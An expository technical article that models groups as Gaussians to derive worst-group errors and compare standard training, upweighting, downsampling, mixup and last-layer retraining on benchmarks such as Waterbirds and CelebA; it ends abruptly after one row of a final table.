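# Gaussian mixture models for comparing robustness and fairness interventions in classification

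## Groups, worst-group error and the interventions being compared

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Training usually aims for a low average error, but the average can be low even when the error on a small part of the population is very high. Many training methods are meant to fix this, but it is hard to tell from tests on real photographs which of them work and why. One line of research therefore replaces the photographs with a Gaussian mixture model, in which the data consist of several groups, each with its own bell-shaped distribution. Each group's error can then be written as a formula, so researchers can compare two methods by comparing their formulas.

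The usual example of the problem comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, to tell blond hair from dark hair. It classified 94.8% of the test photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, count only 180 blond men among 19,962 test photographs, so getting 59% of them wrong adds about half a percentage point to the overall error. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because it was 99.9% on the worst group. The network had apparently memorised the blond men it saw in training without learning much that carried over to new ones.

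### Groups and worst-group error

In the CelebA example, the classifier should predict hair colour, which is the class. Gender is an attribute, meaning another property of the example that may correlate with the class. A group is one combination of class and attribute, so two classes and two attribute values make four groups. In the training data, 94% of the blond people are women, so a network can use signs of gender as evidence about hair colour. Researchers call this link a spurious correlation because it holds for most of the training data but has no part in what makes hair blond, and it fails for blond men.

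Worst-group error is the highest error rate among the groups, max over g of P(prediction ≠ class | group g), and worst-group accuracy is one minus that. The measure is appealing because it bounds the overall error if the same groups later appear in different proportions. The overall error is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. This bound does not extend to groups that nobody defined.

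Larger models have not solved the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models that process images and text together. In comparisons where only model size varied, larger models gained 2.6% on average on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of car images with misleading surroundings.

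### CelebA, Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs: 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. The correlation between gender and hair color was already in the photographs as collected.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The class is waterbird or landbird, the attribute is a water or land background, and in training 95% of each class sits on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land. Standard training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The validation and test sets divide each class evenly between the backgrounds, which matters because many methods use validation images for retraining or tuning. Hill and colleagues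 note that some of the bird labels are also wrong.

Colored MNIST starts from small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. Each image is then tinted red or green. The colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. A classifier trained in the standard way had 17.1% accuracy on that test. The flipped labels limit any classifier that ignores colour to 75% accuracy, and researchers rarely know such a limit for a dataset.

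Later papers use the name more loosely. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, tint 90% of each class in that class's colour and report worst-group errors under 10%. Their labels must be clean, because no classifier could get below 25% error with a quarter of the labels flipped. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

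### The interventions

Standard training (empirical risk minimisation) chooses the classifier f that minimises the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ penalises bad predictions. Every example counts the same, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence on the result.

Upweighting keeps all the examples and multiplies each one's loss by n/(4n_g), where n_g is the size of its group. Downsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Mixup trains on blends λx₁ + (1−λ)x₂ of two examples, where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The original technique blends arbitrary pairs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) restricts the pairs, and the variant relevant here blends two examples of the same class with different attributes, such as a landbird on land and a landbird on water.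 The blended background mixes land and water, so it is less predictive of the class.

The comparison below applies each method to the same 1,000 examples, in the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, using Welfert and colleagues' definitions.

| Group | Standard training | Upweighting | Downsampling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 730, weight 0.34 each | 12 | in 768 blends, about 1 per image |
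| Landbird on water | 38 | 38, weight 6.6 each | 12 | in 768 blends, about 20 per image |
| Waterbird on land | 12 | 12, weight 20.8 each | 12 | in 232 blends, about 19 per image |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 220, weight 1.1 each | 12 | in 232 blends, about 1 per image |
| Training examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 48 | 1,000 blends |

Upweighting gives every group a total weight of 250. One waterbird on land then counts for as much as 61 landbirds on land, so training depends heavily on single images, which is a particular problem if a label is wrong. Downsampling reaches the same balance by discarding 952 examples. Mixup keeps every example, but all 232 waterbird blends draw on the same 12 images of waterbirds on land, and the classes stay imbalanced at 768 to 232. Most of the theory avoids class imbalance by assuming classes of equal size and two equally small minority groups. The minority share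 π0 is the fraction of the data in each minority group, so π0 = 1/4 means all four groups are the same size.

Last-layer retraining starts with a network trained in the standard way, freezes every layer except the last, and refits that layer on further data. The frozen layers convert an image into a vector x, the network's representation of the image. The last layer computes a score w·x + b and compares it with a threshold, so retraining changes only w and b. It can be combined with any of the methods in the table.

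Retraining only the last layer can help only if the frozen layers already contain the right information. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found good evidence that they often do. A network trained on their reconstruction of Waterbirds reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without minority examples went from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had learned to recognise birds, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. One exception was a test that paired easy digits with harder photographs of cars and trucks, where the vehicle feature was difficult to recover if the digit had predicted the class perfectly in training.

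Kirichenko and colleagues refit the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group, a method they called deep feature reweighting. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of the held-out data and found that balance accounts for most of the gain, because retraining on data as imbalanced as the original training set brought no significant improvement. So the choice between upweighting, downsampling and mixup still matters when only the last layer is retrained. It is also much simpler to study in that setting, because the only remaining step is fitting a linear classifier to fixed vectors.

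### Why benchmark scores do not settle the comparison

Choosing a method by its benchmark scores is difficult because the best method varies between benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined published scores for 22 methods and found that deep feature reweighting, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Scores on those two datasets were negatively correlated across the methods, and even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. In *SAGE* (2026), deep feature reweighting is three points ahead of group DRO on Waterbirds. Group DRO, which trains against whichever group has the highest loss, is ahead on CelebA, but by less than the variation between runs.

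Bell and colleagues also measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, by checking how much better a reweighted model explains the worst group's labels than a standard one. CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and NICO++ −0.47. A method that removes spurious correlations has little to remove in NICO++, so poor results there don't necessarily count against it.

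A dataset's difficulty depends on how often class and attribute coincide, how easily the model detects the attribute, and how easily it detects the class. A photograph collection fixes all three, and its groups can also differ in other ways, such as in how many wrong labels they contain. When one method beats another, it is hard to tell which of these features was responsible, and so whether the result will hold on another dataset.

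Nobody knows the distribution that produced the CelebA photographs, or the lowest worst-group error that any classifier could reach on it. If several good methods all reach a worst-group accuracy just below 90%, the remaining errors might come from the methods or from photographs where the hair color is ambiguous. With only 180 blond men in the test set, an accuracy of 88% on that group also has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is larger than many of the differences that papers report.

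Tuning also adds noise to the comparison. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that papers proposing new methods differ in their baselines, datasets, metrics and training protocols. They also found that validation sets with very few minority examples make the choice of settings unreliable. The common workaround is to select models by worst-group validation accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does so for every method it compares, including methods that need no group labels during training. This applies the same selection rule to every method, but it assumes group labels that a practitioner may not have.

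### Data with a known distribution

Researchers can instead specify the data distribution themselves, which lets them change one quantity while holding the rest fixed, and calculate the best achievable error instead of guessing at it. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) generated 3,000 examples with 100 "core" coordinates centred on +1 or −1 according to the class and 100 "spurious" coordinates centred on +1 or −1 according to the attribute. Separate noise levels control how easy each signal is to detect. With upweighted training, small models reduced the worst-group error to 28.5%, while very large ones levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers set the means of the spurious coordinates to zero, the disadvantage of large models disappeared, which identifies the spurious signal as the cause. Gender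 cannot be removed as cleanly from the faces in CelebA. However, the conclusions are about the invented distribution, and whether they carry over to real networks is an empirical question.

Ronald Fisher introduced linear discriminant analysis in 1936 to separate two classes with a linear rule. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance (the same spread and shape around their means), the best possible rule is linear. The 2020 simulations used Gaussian features to model spurious correlations, mainly to explain the behaviour of large models. Yao and colleagues then modelled each of the four groups with its own Gaussian and proved that their selective mixup has a lower worst-group error than standard training or ordinary mixup when the spurious correlation is strong enough and data are plentiful.

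Their theorem ranks the methods without giving the size of the gap. Two years later, Welfert and colleagues derived the exact errors, added upweighting and downsampling, and included the minority share explicitly in the formulas. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, extend a related Gaussian model to arbitrary group proportions. In one setting, full balance gave an accuracy of 0.921, averaged over the groups, but a tenth of the configurations they tried reached at least 0.918, so balance may be a less special target than the interventions above imply.

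### The bell curve and Φ

A Gaussian distribution, also called a normal distribution, is a bell curve defined by its mean, which locates the peak, and its standard deviation, which sets the width. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Φ(z) is the fraction of values below z when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. Because the curve is symmetric, Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z).

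Suppose a group's correct answer is "above the threshold" and its scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The classifier errs whenever a score falls below the threshold t, which happens with probability Φ((t − m)/s). The group's error therefore depends only on how far its mean score is above or below the threshold, measured in standard deviations. The error is 2.3% when the mean is two standard deviations above the threshold and 50% when the mean is at the threshold. If the blond men in CelebA had bell-shaped scores, their 58.9% error would put their mean score about 0.22 standard deviations on the wrong side of the threshold, and reducing the error to 10% would take a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations.

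## Modelling each group as a Gaussian and why the error has a formula

Using Φ((t − m)/s) requires the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores, but the last layer of a network receives vectors, with 2,048 coordinates for ResNet-50. The group-Gaussian model assumes that each group's vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, which determines both quantities for any linear classifier.

### The model

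For Waterbirds, let y = 1 for waterbirds and y = 0 for landbirds, and let a = 1 for a water background and a = 0 for land. In the model, the representation x of an image from group (y, a) follows a Gaussian distribution with mean vector μ(y,a) and covariance matrix Σ:

x | (y, a) ~ N(μ(y,a), Σ)

Points drawn from a Gaussian in many dimensions form a cloud that is densest at the mean. The covariance matrix Σ describes the cloud's shape. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. All four groups share the same Σ, so their clouds differ only in where they are centred. The remaining parameters are the group shares π(y,a), the fractions of the data in each group. Upweighting and downsampling change only the effective group shares in the training loss, while mixup also changes the clouds.

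### From a vector to an error rate

To find the distribution of the last layer's score w·x + b within one group, we can write x = μ + z, where μ is the group's mean and z is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. The score is then (w·μ + b) + w·z. The first term is fixed, so only w·z is random.

Any such noise vector can be written as z = Au, where the entries of u are independent standard Gaussians and AAᵀ = Σ. So w·z is a weighted sum of the entries of u, with weights Aᵀw. A weighted sum of independent standard Gaussians is Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights, which is wᵀAAᵀw = wᵀΣw. The group's scores are therefore Gaussian with mean w·μ + b and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), however many coordinates x has.

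With a threshold t, the classifier gets a waterbird wrong when its score falls below t and a landbird wrong when its score is above t. The group errors are

- waterbirds: Φ(−(w·μ(1,a) + b − t) / √(wᵀΣw))
- landbirds: Φ((w·μ(0,a) + b − t) / √(wᵀΣw))

In both cases the error is Φ(−d), where d is the distance from the group's mean to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations of the score and positive when the mean is on the correct side. Doubling w, b and t doubles both the distance in score units and the standard deviation, so d and the error stay the same. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) gives the same derivation line by line for two classes with Σ equal to the identity matrix, where the standard deviation of the score is the length of w.

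*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. Each image has two coordinates. The first describes the bird and is centred on +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The second describes the background and is centred on +2 for water and −2 for land. The noise in each coordinate is independent with variance 1, and both b and the threshold are zero.

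Take waterbirds on land, whose mean is (1, −2), and a classifier with weights (1, 2). The mean score is 1×1 + 2×(−2) = −3, and the standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. The mean is on the wrong side of the threshold by 3/2.24 ≈ 1.34 standard deviations, so the error is Φ(1.34) ≈ 91%. Repeating this for the other groups, and for a classifier that ignores the background, gives:

| Group | Mean | Error with weights (1, 2) | Error with weights (1, 0) |
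|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (−1, −2) | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 2) | 91.0% | 15.9% |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 91.0% | 15.9% |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 1.3% | 15.9% |

If 95% of the images have the matching background, the first classifier has an average error of about 5.8%, much better than 15.9%, so minimizing average error alone will favour it. Garg and colleagues also prove that 15.9% is the lowest worst-group error a linear classifier can achieve here. With weights (w₁, w₂), the worse-off groups have a mean at most (w₁ − 2|w₂|)/√(w₁² + w₂²) standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary. This bound never exceeds 1 and equals 1 only when w₂ = 0 and w₁ is positive.

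### The two gaps and Mahalanobis distance

Two differences between means summarise the arrangement of the groups. The class gap is Δy = μ(1,a) − μ(0,a), the step from landbirds to waterbirds on the same background. The attribute gap is Δa = μ(y,1) − μ(y,0), the step from land to water for the same kind of bird. (Welfert and colleagues subtract in the other direction for the attribute, which flips a sign in their formulas.)

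Most versions of the model assume that the class gap is the same on both backgrounds. Rearranging μ(1,1) − μ(0,1) = μ(1,0) − μ(0,0) shows that the attribute gap is then also the same for both classes. The four means are the corners of a parallelogram with sides Δy and Δa. Each corner is half a class gap and half an attribute gap away from the centre, so if the boundary passes through the centre, the group errors are

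- matching background: Φ(−(w·Δy + w·Δa) / (2√(wᵀΣw)))
- mismatched background: Φ(−(w·Δy − w·Δa) / (2√(wᵀΣw)))

When the classifier relies on the background (w·Δa is positive), the majority groups move away from the boundary and the minority groups move towards it by the same number of standard deviations. The training penalty in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* comes from separating the attribute term from the class term, and it discourages the first and rewards the second.

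A gap is only useful to a classifier if it is large compared with the noise in its direction. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. The Mahalanobis length of a vector v is

‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In one dimension, this is the length of v divided by the standard deviation. In several dimensions, it is the ordinary length of v after stretching and rotating the space so that every cloud is round with standard deviation 1.

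This distance determines the lowest error a linear rule can achieve. Suppose two equally common Gaussians share the covariance Σ, their means differ by Δ, and a linear boundary with normal vector w lies halfway between them. Each then has error Φ(−w·Δ / (2√(wᵀΣw))). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·Δ/√(wᵀΣw) is at most ‖Δ‖ = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), with equality when w points along Σ⁻¹Δ. The lowest possible error is therefore Φ(−‖Δ‖/2), which is 15.9% at a distance of 2 and 2.3% at a distance of 4.

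Ordinary distances can be misleading because they ignore how noise varies by direction. In the synthetic data of Welfert and colleagues, the attribute is easier to detect than the class, even though the class gap has an ordinary length of 0.35 and the attribute gap only 0.25. Σ has variances of 0.002 and 0.003 and a covariance of 0.002, so the noise is much larger in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis lengths, which account for this, are 5.6 for the class gap and 7.9 for the attribute gap. The "Σ-norm" in the paper on embedding regularization is a different quantity, √(vᵀΣv), which gets larger when a gap lies in a noisy direction.

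### Why the theory uses squared loss

The error formula holds for any w and b, but comparing training methods also requires knowing which w and b each method produces. These values depend on the loss. Welfert and colleagues use squared loss, (y − w·x − b)², which treats the class labels 0 and 1 as numbers to predict, and they set the threshold at 1/2.

The derivative of a square is linear in w and b, so setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives linear equations. Their solution is

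w = Var(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y), b = E[y] − w·E[x]

where Var(x) is the covariance matrix of the whole dataset, including the spread between the group means as well as Σ. With upweighting, weighted averages replace the ordinary ones. Everything on the right-hand side is a mean or a covariance, so the Gaussian shape plays no part in finding the weights. It matters only afterwards, when Φ converts distances into errors. If each class is a single Gaussian with the same Σ, the solution also points along Σ⁻¹Δ, the best possible direction.

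Logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, is the more common choice for classifiers. With labels written as ±1, it is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and its minimiser satisfies

E[y x / (1 + exp(y(w·x + b)))] = 0

Here w appears in an exponential that is averaged over a Gaussian mixture, and in general it can't be isolated. The paper on embedding regularization gets a closed form, w proportional to Σ⁻¹(Δy + Δa), by assuming that the minority groups are practically absent, so that each class is a single Gaussian and the logistic model is exactly right. That assumption works for showing how standard training fails, but not for describing what happens as the minority share changes.

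The choice of loss also matters when data is limited. Stromberg and colleagues show that training with any convex loss reduces to four equations in four unknowns when the dimension and the number of examples are both large. These equations generally have to be solved numerically, but squared loss simplifies them and gives explicit answers in some cases.

Squared loss is a slightly odd way to train a classifier, because a waterbird with a score of 3 incurs a loss of 4 even though it is well on the correct side of the decision boundary. Stromberg and colleagues argue that squared loss often performs as well as cross-entropy in practice, especially when fine-tuning on little data. Welfert and colleagues instead use logistic loss with a penalty on large weights in their image experiments, because the leading methods do. Their experiments therefore test whether the theory's conclusions hold for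 a different loss as well as for real data.

### What each assumption contributes

The error formula depends on the Gaussian shape. Without it, a mean and a standard deviation only loosely constrain how often scores cross the boundary. If a group's mean is two standard deviations on the correct side, the error is 2.3% for a Gaussian, but for an arbitrary distribution the best general upper bound is 20% (from Cantelli's inequality, 1/(1 + 2²)). But only the score has to be Gaussian, which is a weaker requirement than a Gaussian vector. A sum over many coordinates is often close to Gaussian even when the individual coordinates are not. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) assume Gaussian noise in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, but note that their results extend fairly easily to sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are about as light as a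 Gaussian's or lighter.

The error formula would survive without a shared covariance, since each group could have its own Σ in the denominator. But a linear rule would no longer be the best way to separate two groups. The best rule compares the two densities, and the logarithm of their ratio contains the term

½ xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x

This is zero for every x only if the covariances are equal. Otherwise the boundary is the solution of a quadratic equation and is generally curved.

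Suppose, in one dimension, that one group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an equally common group has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The best rule assigns a point to the second group if it lies above 1.24 or below −2.57, because the wider bell curve is higher in both tails. A linear rule has only one threshold, which raises the average error slightly here, from 22.7% to 23.0%. The increase is much larger when the groups differ mainly in spread. With equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the error rises from 25.8% with two thresholds to 37.9% with one.

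Even with a shared covariance, the best rule for separating the *classes* is usually curved, because each class is a mixture of two Gaussians. Suppose 95% of each class has the matching background and the two gaps are orthogonal in the sense explained below. The density ratio then implies that the background should shift the log-odds of "waterbird" by at most ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 in either direction, however clearly the image shows water, whereas a linear score does not limit this shift. The theory studies linear rules because the last layer is linear, so its optimum is the best linear classifier, which in general is not the best classifier overall. On balanced data, the background term vanishes and the two classifiers are the same.

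The four group means form a parallelogram when the gap between the classes is the same for each attribute. Equal gaps reduce the four mean vectors to a centre and two gaps, and they give the two minority groups the same error whenever the boundary passes through the centre. In the example from Garg and colleagues, the gaps would differ if water hid the birds' feet, so that waterbirds on water were centred on 0.5 in the bird coordinate instead of 1. The classifier that ignores the background would then have an error of 30.9% on that group and 15.9% on each of the other three. The worst group would be a majority group, so a method that only corrects for group size would focus on the wrong groups.

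If the group shares are symmetric, π0 alone describes the imbalance, because each majority group has share 1/2 − π0. Reflecting the data through the centre then only swaps the classes, so the squared-loss boundary passes through the centre. When class sizes differ, the boundary moves towards the rarer class. Stromberg and colleagues model two classes with means 4 apart in Mahalanobis distance and a 20:80 split. With unlimited data, their formula for standard training gives errors of 6.3% on the rare class and 0.7% on the common one, whereas a boundary in the middle would give 2.3% on both. Real datasets are not symmetric. In CelebA, for example, gender is heavily skewed among blond people but almost evenly split among the rest.

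The last assumption is that the gaps are orthogonal under the inverse of Σ, meaning ΔaᵀΣ⁻¹Δy = 0. The direction that best separates the classes, w = Σ⁻¹Δy, then has w·Δa = 0, so a classifier can ignore the attribute without losing any information about the class. The gaps need not be at right angles in the usual sense. In Welfert and colleagues' synthetic data, they satisfy the condition exactly even though they lie along lines 45° apart.

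If the gaps are not orthogonal after the stretching that makes the clouds round, ignoring the attribute increases the error. With an angle θ between them, a classifier with w·Δa = 0 has an effective class distance of only ‖Δy‖ sin θ. For a distance of 4 and an angle of 60°, the error on every group rises from 2.3% to 4.2%. Welfert and colleagues derive the weights for each intervention without assuming orthogonality, but they use it to rank the resulting errors.

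### The same model, one attribute at a time

Pan and colleagues build orthogonality into the notation. They split the representation into blocks, one per attribute, and treat the class as the first attribute, so a₁ = y. All attributes take the values ±1. Given its attribute, each block is Gaussian,

zₙ | aₙ ~ N(aₙμₙ, Σₙ)

and the noise in different blocks is independent. With two attributes, the four means are (±μ₁, ±μ₂). The class gap is 2μ₁ in the first block and zero in the second, and the attribute gap is the reverse, so the means form a parallelogram and the gaps are automatically orthogonal under the inverse of Σ. Conversely, any four-group model with those two properties takes this form after a shift and a linear change of coordinates.

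The separability of each attribute is mₙ = μₙᵀΣₙ⁻¹μₙ. Pan and colleagues call this a Mahalanobis distance, following *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024), which studied the symmetric version of the model. It is the square of the Mahalanobis distance from the centre to a group mean, so the distance between the classes is 2√m₁.

Three parameters now describe the group shares. β is the fraction of examples in the positive class, and α₊ and α₋ are the fractions of the positive and negative classes whose second attribute matches the label. For Waterbirds these are about 0.23, 0.95 and 0.95. The symmetric model is the special case β = 1/2 and α₊ = α₋ = 1 − 2π0. These parameters can describe any shares of the four groups defined by two attributes. With three attributes, the same scheme has five parameters for eight groups, which is enough only if the extra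 attributes are independent of each other within each class.

The best weights have the form Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ in the first block and τΣ₂⁻¹μ₂ in the second, where τ measures how much the classifier relies on the second attribute. The accuracy on group (a₁, a₂) is

½ [1 + erf((m₁ + τa₁a₂m₂ + a₁b) / √(2(m₁ + τ²m₂)))]

The error function erf is related to the bell curve's cumulative distribution Φ by ½[1 + erf(z/√2)] = Φ(z), so this accuracy is one minus the error formula derived above. The version printed in the paper has a sign error for the negative class, but the terms in its later derivation are correct. When τ and b are zero, the accuracy is Φ(√m₁) for every group. For m₁ = 2 this is 0.921, which Pan and colleagues report for balanced data.

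Pan and colleagues choose τ and b to maximise training accuracy directly, without a substitute such as squared loss. This suits their aim of finding what any mix of groups could achieve, but τ and b then appear inside exponentials and have to be found numerically. Wang and Wang also show that several classifiers can be optimal when the correlation is nearly perfect and the spurious attribute is much easier to detect than the class, specifically when m₂ is at least m₁ + 4√(m₁ + 1) + 4 (about 12.9 for m₁ = 2). With squared loss, the equations are linear and have exactly one solution if Σ is invertible.

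## Comparing the interventions when data are unlimited

With unlimited data, the result of training does not depend on chance. Each method produces its population optimum, the classifier that minimises its expected loss, and the error formula gives that classifier's error on each group. Any difference between two methods therefore comes from the losses they minimise.

### Upweighting and downsampling have the same optimum

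Let L_g(f) be the expected loss of a classifier f on group g. If the group makes up a share π_g of the data and each of its examples has weight c_g, training minimises

Σ_g π_g c_g L_g(f)

With four groups, upweighting sets each group's weight to c_g = 1/(4π_g), so every product π_g c_g equals 1/4. Downsampling leaves the weights at 1 but changes every share π_g to 1/4. Both methods therefore minimise ¼ Σ_g L_g(f) and have the same minimisers.

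This is Welfert and colleagues' whole proof. It assumes only that every group has some data, so it does not depend on Gaussian data, a linear classifier or a particular loss. With G groups, 1/G replaces 1/4. The result still holds if both objectives include the same penalty on large weights, so it covers deep feature reweighting, which uses such a penalty. Below, "balancing" means either method.

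The same argument works for targets other than equal shares. Weighting group g by q_g/π_g gives the objective Σ_g q_g L_g(f), the same one that training would minimise on data collected in shares q_g. With unlimited data, choosing group weights is therefore equivalent to choosing the share of data to collect from each group.

Welfert and colleagues present the equivalence as new to the best of their knowledge, but An, Ying and Zhu (2020) had already written down the identity for two groups in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. They studied why the two methods still behave differently in practice. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after looking at one or a few random examples. With upweighting, examples from a rare group appear seldom but cause very large steps, while resampling makes them appear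 more often and cause ordinary steps. The average step is the same, but the variance of the steps can be much larger with upweighting.

In one example from An and colleagues, the loss has two minima, and the better one belongs to a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample. For training to stay near that minimum, the learning rate (step size) must be at most 1/3 with upweighting and at most 2 with resampling. At a rate of 0.5, upweighted training started close to the better minimum but moved to the worse one within a few steps. This matters less for last-layer retraining with squared loss, which has a single minimum that can be found exactly by solving linear equations. The methods also differ when data are limited, because downsampling has fewer examples to learn from and because, as Stromberg and colleagues show, the usual inverse-frequency weights are optimal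 only as the dimension ratio goes to zero.

### The optimal weights under squared loss

Standard training and mixup have different objectives from balancing, so comparing them requires the model weights. Under squared loss these are w = Var(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y), as derived earlier. We assume equal class sizes, two minority groups each with share π0, and four group means that form a parallelogram.

Let u be the difference between the two class means and M the covariance within a class. Then Cov(x, y) = ¼u and Var(x) = M + ¼uuᵀ, so we only need u and M for each method to find its weights.

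For standard training, a fraction 2π0 of each class has the mismatched background. Water is therefore more common among waterbirds than among landbirds by 1 − 4π0, which adds that multiple of the attribute gap to the difference between the class means:

u = Δy + (1 − 4π0)Δa

The mixture of backgrounds also adds variance within each class, so M = Σ + 2π0(1 − 2π0)ΔaΔaᵀ. Balancing is the special case π0 = 1/4, where u = Δy and M = Σ + ¼ΔaΔaᵀ.

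A mixup blend λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ combines one image from each background, so its mean is halfway between the two group means and u is again Δy. Averaging two independent images reduces the noise, and the random λ moves the blend back and forth along the attribute gap. Together these give M = 2E[λ²]Σ + Var(λ)ΔaΔaᵀ. The optimal weights are then

- standard training: w = ¼(Σ + 2π0(1 − 2π0)ΔaΔaᵀ + ¼uuᵀ)⁻¹u
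- balancing: w = ¼(Σ + ¼ΔaΔaᵀ + ¼ΔyΔyᵀ)⁻¹Δy
- mixup: w = ¼(2E[λ²]Σ + Var(λ)ΔaΔaᵀ + ¼ΔyΔyᵀ)⁻¹Δy

In each case the boundary passes through the centre of the parallelogram.

The expressions become easier to compare after some simplification. Only the direction of w affects the errors. Rearranging (M + ¼uuᵀ)w = ¼u gives Mw = ¼(1 − u·w)u, so w points along M⁻¹u and the last term in each bracket drops out. The direction then has the form

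w ∝ Σ⁻¹(Δy + τΔa)

where τ measures how much the classifier uses the attribute, as it did in the model of Pan and colleagues. Write ψ = ΔaᵀΣ⁻¹Δy for the overlap between the gaps, which is zero when they are orthogonal. Substituting this form into Mw ∝ u and matching the coefficients of Δa gives

τ = (g − vψ) / (1 + v‖Δa‖²)

Here g is the coefficient of Δa in u, and v is the coefficient of ΔaΔaᵀ in M after rescaling M so that Σ has coefficient 1.

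| Method | g | v |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 − 4π0 | 2π0(1 − 2π0) |
| Balancing | 0 | 1/4 |
| Mixup, λ from Beta(k, k) | 0 | 1/(4(1 + k)) |

The Beta(k, k) distribution is a common choice for λ. It is uniform between 0 and 1 when k = 1 and concentrates around 1/2 as k grows. When k is close to 0, λ is almost always near 0 or 1, so each blend is nearly an unmixed image with a randomly chosen background. Mixup then has the same v as balancing.

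### Orthogonal gaps

If ψ = 0, balancing and mixup both have τ = 0. Their weights point along Σ⁻¹Δy, they ignore the attribute, and every group has error

Φ(−‖Δy‖/2)

No linear classifier can have a lower worst-group error. Within any one background, the two class means are ‖Δy‖ apart, so at least one of the two groups has an error this large wherever the boundary lies.

Standard training has τ = (1 − 4π0)/(1 + 2π0(1 − 2π0)‖Δa‖²), which is positive whenever π0 is below 1/4. Its minority groups have error

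Φ(−(‖Δy‖² − τ‖Δa‖²) / (2√(‖Δy‖² + τ²‖Δa‖²)))

A positive τ makes the numerator smaller and the denominator larger, and both changes raise the error above Φ(−‖Δy‖/2). This proves Welfert and colleagues' theorem that balancing and mixup perform equally well and standard training performs worse. They also show that the worst-group error of standard training falls steadily as the minority share rises, until it matches that of the other two methods at π0 = 1/4.

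Their synthetic data show how large the difference can be. In the sign convention used here, the parameters are

Δy = (−1/4, −1/4), Δa = (0, −1/4), Σ = [[0.002, 0.002], [0.002, 0.003]], π0 = 1/64

These parameters give ‖Δy‖² = 31.25, ‖Δa‖² = 62.5 and ψ = 0. After balancing or mixup, every group has error Φ(−2.80) ≈ 0.26%. Standard training has τ = 0.9375/2.892 ≈ 0.324, which gives a majority error of about 0.001% and a minority error of Φ(−0.89) ≈ 18.6%, about 70 times the error after balancing or mixup.

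The average error of standard training is only 0.58% because the two minority groups together make up 1/32 of the data. This is still more than twice the 0.26% error with balancing, so standard training is worse even on the data it trained on. This can happen because using the background lowers the squared loss by bringing the scores of majority images closer to 0 and 1, even when those images are already classified correctly.

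Choosing τ to minimise the average error directly, as Pan and colleagues do, gives τ ≈ 0.105 for the same data, with a minority error of 1.5% and an average error of 0.09%. Most of the 18.6% therefore comes from combining imbalance with squared loss, and a theory built on a different loss would predict a much smaller benefit from balancing.

The minority share also has a strong effect. With everything else in the example held fixed, the formulas give:

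| Minority share π0 | Standard training, worst group | Standard training, average | Balancing, every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 74.7% | 0.58% | 0.26% |
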